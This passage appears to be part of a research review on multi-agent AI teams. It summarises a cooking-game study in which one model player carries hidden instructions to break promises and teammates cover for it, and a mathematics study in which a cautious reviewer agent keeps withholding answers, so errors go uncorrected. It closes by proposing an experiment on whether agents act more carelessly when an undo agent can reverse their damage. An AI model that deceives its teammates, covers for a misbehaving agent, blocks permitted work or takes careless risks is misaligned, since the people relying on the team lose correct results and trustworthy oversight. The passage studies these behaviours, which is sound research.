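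In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) ran 720 episodes of a cooking game with four players, all of them GPT-5.4 mini. In three quarters of the episodes, one player had hidden instructions to misbehave, for example by promising to do one thing and doing another. Messages from its teammates could not change its actions, so the team could recover only by working around it. The teammates named the culprit in at least 88% of the episodes for every kind of misbehaviour, but recovery depended on whether the same message also described the problem, such as a pot with only tomatoes in it. When a player broke its promises, 48.3% of the corrective messages came from teammates who changed their own plans to cover for it, which this report calls compensation.

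Heo and colleagues also tried telling the players to identify who was causing a breakdown. This helped against the player that was hardest to detect, but it cut the number of soups by 37.5% when nobody was misbehaving. Having a single safety lead watch for culprits, instead of every agent, might avoid this loss, but the kitchen experiment did not include one.

### Fixed roles and recovery from errors

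A team with a cleaner has fixed roles, which can get in the way of correcting errors. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of three agents solving competition mathematics problems. In one arrangement, a planner broke down the problem, an executor solved it and a reviewer decided whether to submit the answer. In the other, all three agents received the same general instruction to work on the problem together. An automatic evaluator marked each submission and gave a hint if it was wrong. Each team had six cycles per problem and could submit once per cycle.

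With the model Gemma 4, roles made no difference to the first answer. But when the first answer was wrong, teams with roles corrected it 22.2% of the time, and teams without roles 60.9% of the time. Of the 236 problems that both kinds of team first got wrong, 89 were corrected only by the team without roles and 4 only by the team with roles. Teams without roles also recovered more often in the other four combinations of model and benchmark.

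Teams with roles recovered less often in large part because of the reviewer. On the problems they first got wrong, they submitted an average of 1.27 answers, against 3.20 for teams without roles, and so received far less feedback. On 84 of these 316 problems, the reviewer never approved an answer. Yang and colleagues then kept the role instructions but submitted the team's answer in every cycle, whether or not the reviewer approved it. On 400 problems, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, with no detectable difference from the team without roles. This was a single exploratory run with one model, but it suggests that the reviewer's control over submissions caused the harm, not the division of labour.

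Stricter roles did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues enforced the roles through message formats that left the planner no place to write an answer. Final accuracy did not improve, and 8% to 17% of runs never finished because agents kept producing messages that broke the format.

This is a reason for a team with an undo agent to be careful about which agents may call on it. If a cautious reviewer must approve every repair, mistakes may go uncorrected for the same reason that wrong answers did here. But a wrong answer to a mathematics problem damages nothing, so submitting often does little harm beyond using up evaluations. A mover that learns by trial and error leaves dirt on the rug with each failed attempt, so a strict reviewer would be useful there.

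### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varies only whether an agent has a teammate who can repair its mistakes. The safety lead could make repairs, but it also had sole responsibility and was told to check the whole program. The cooks who covered for a misbehaving player were present in every episode. The STRATUS test did remove only the ability to undo actions, but its results don't show whether the mitigation agent took greater risks when an undo agent could reverse its actions.

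To measure moral hazard, researchers could give the same agent the same tasks with and without an undo agent, and count its damaging actions before any reversal. In half of the runs with an undo agent, they would not tell the acting agent about it. If damage rose only when the agent knew about the undo agent, that would point to carelessness. A rise in both cases would suggest another cause, such as the undo agent's changes confusing the agent whose work it reverses. The same set-up could test the proposal to count repairs against the agent that made them necessary, by doing so in some runs and counting them against no agent in others.
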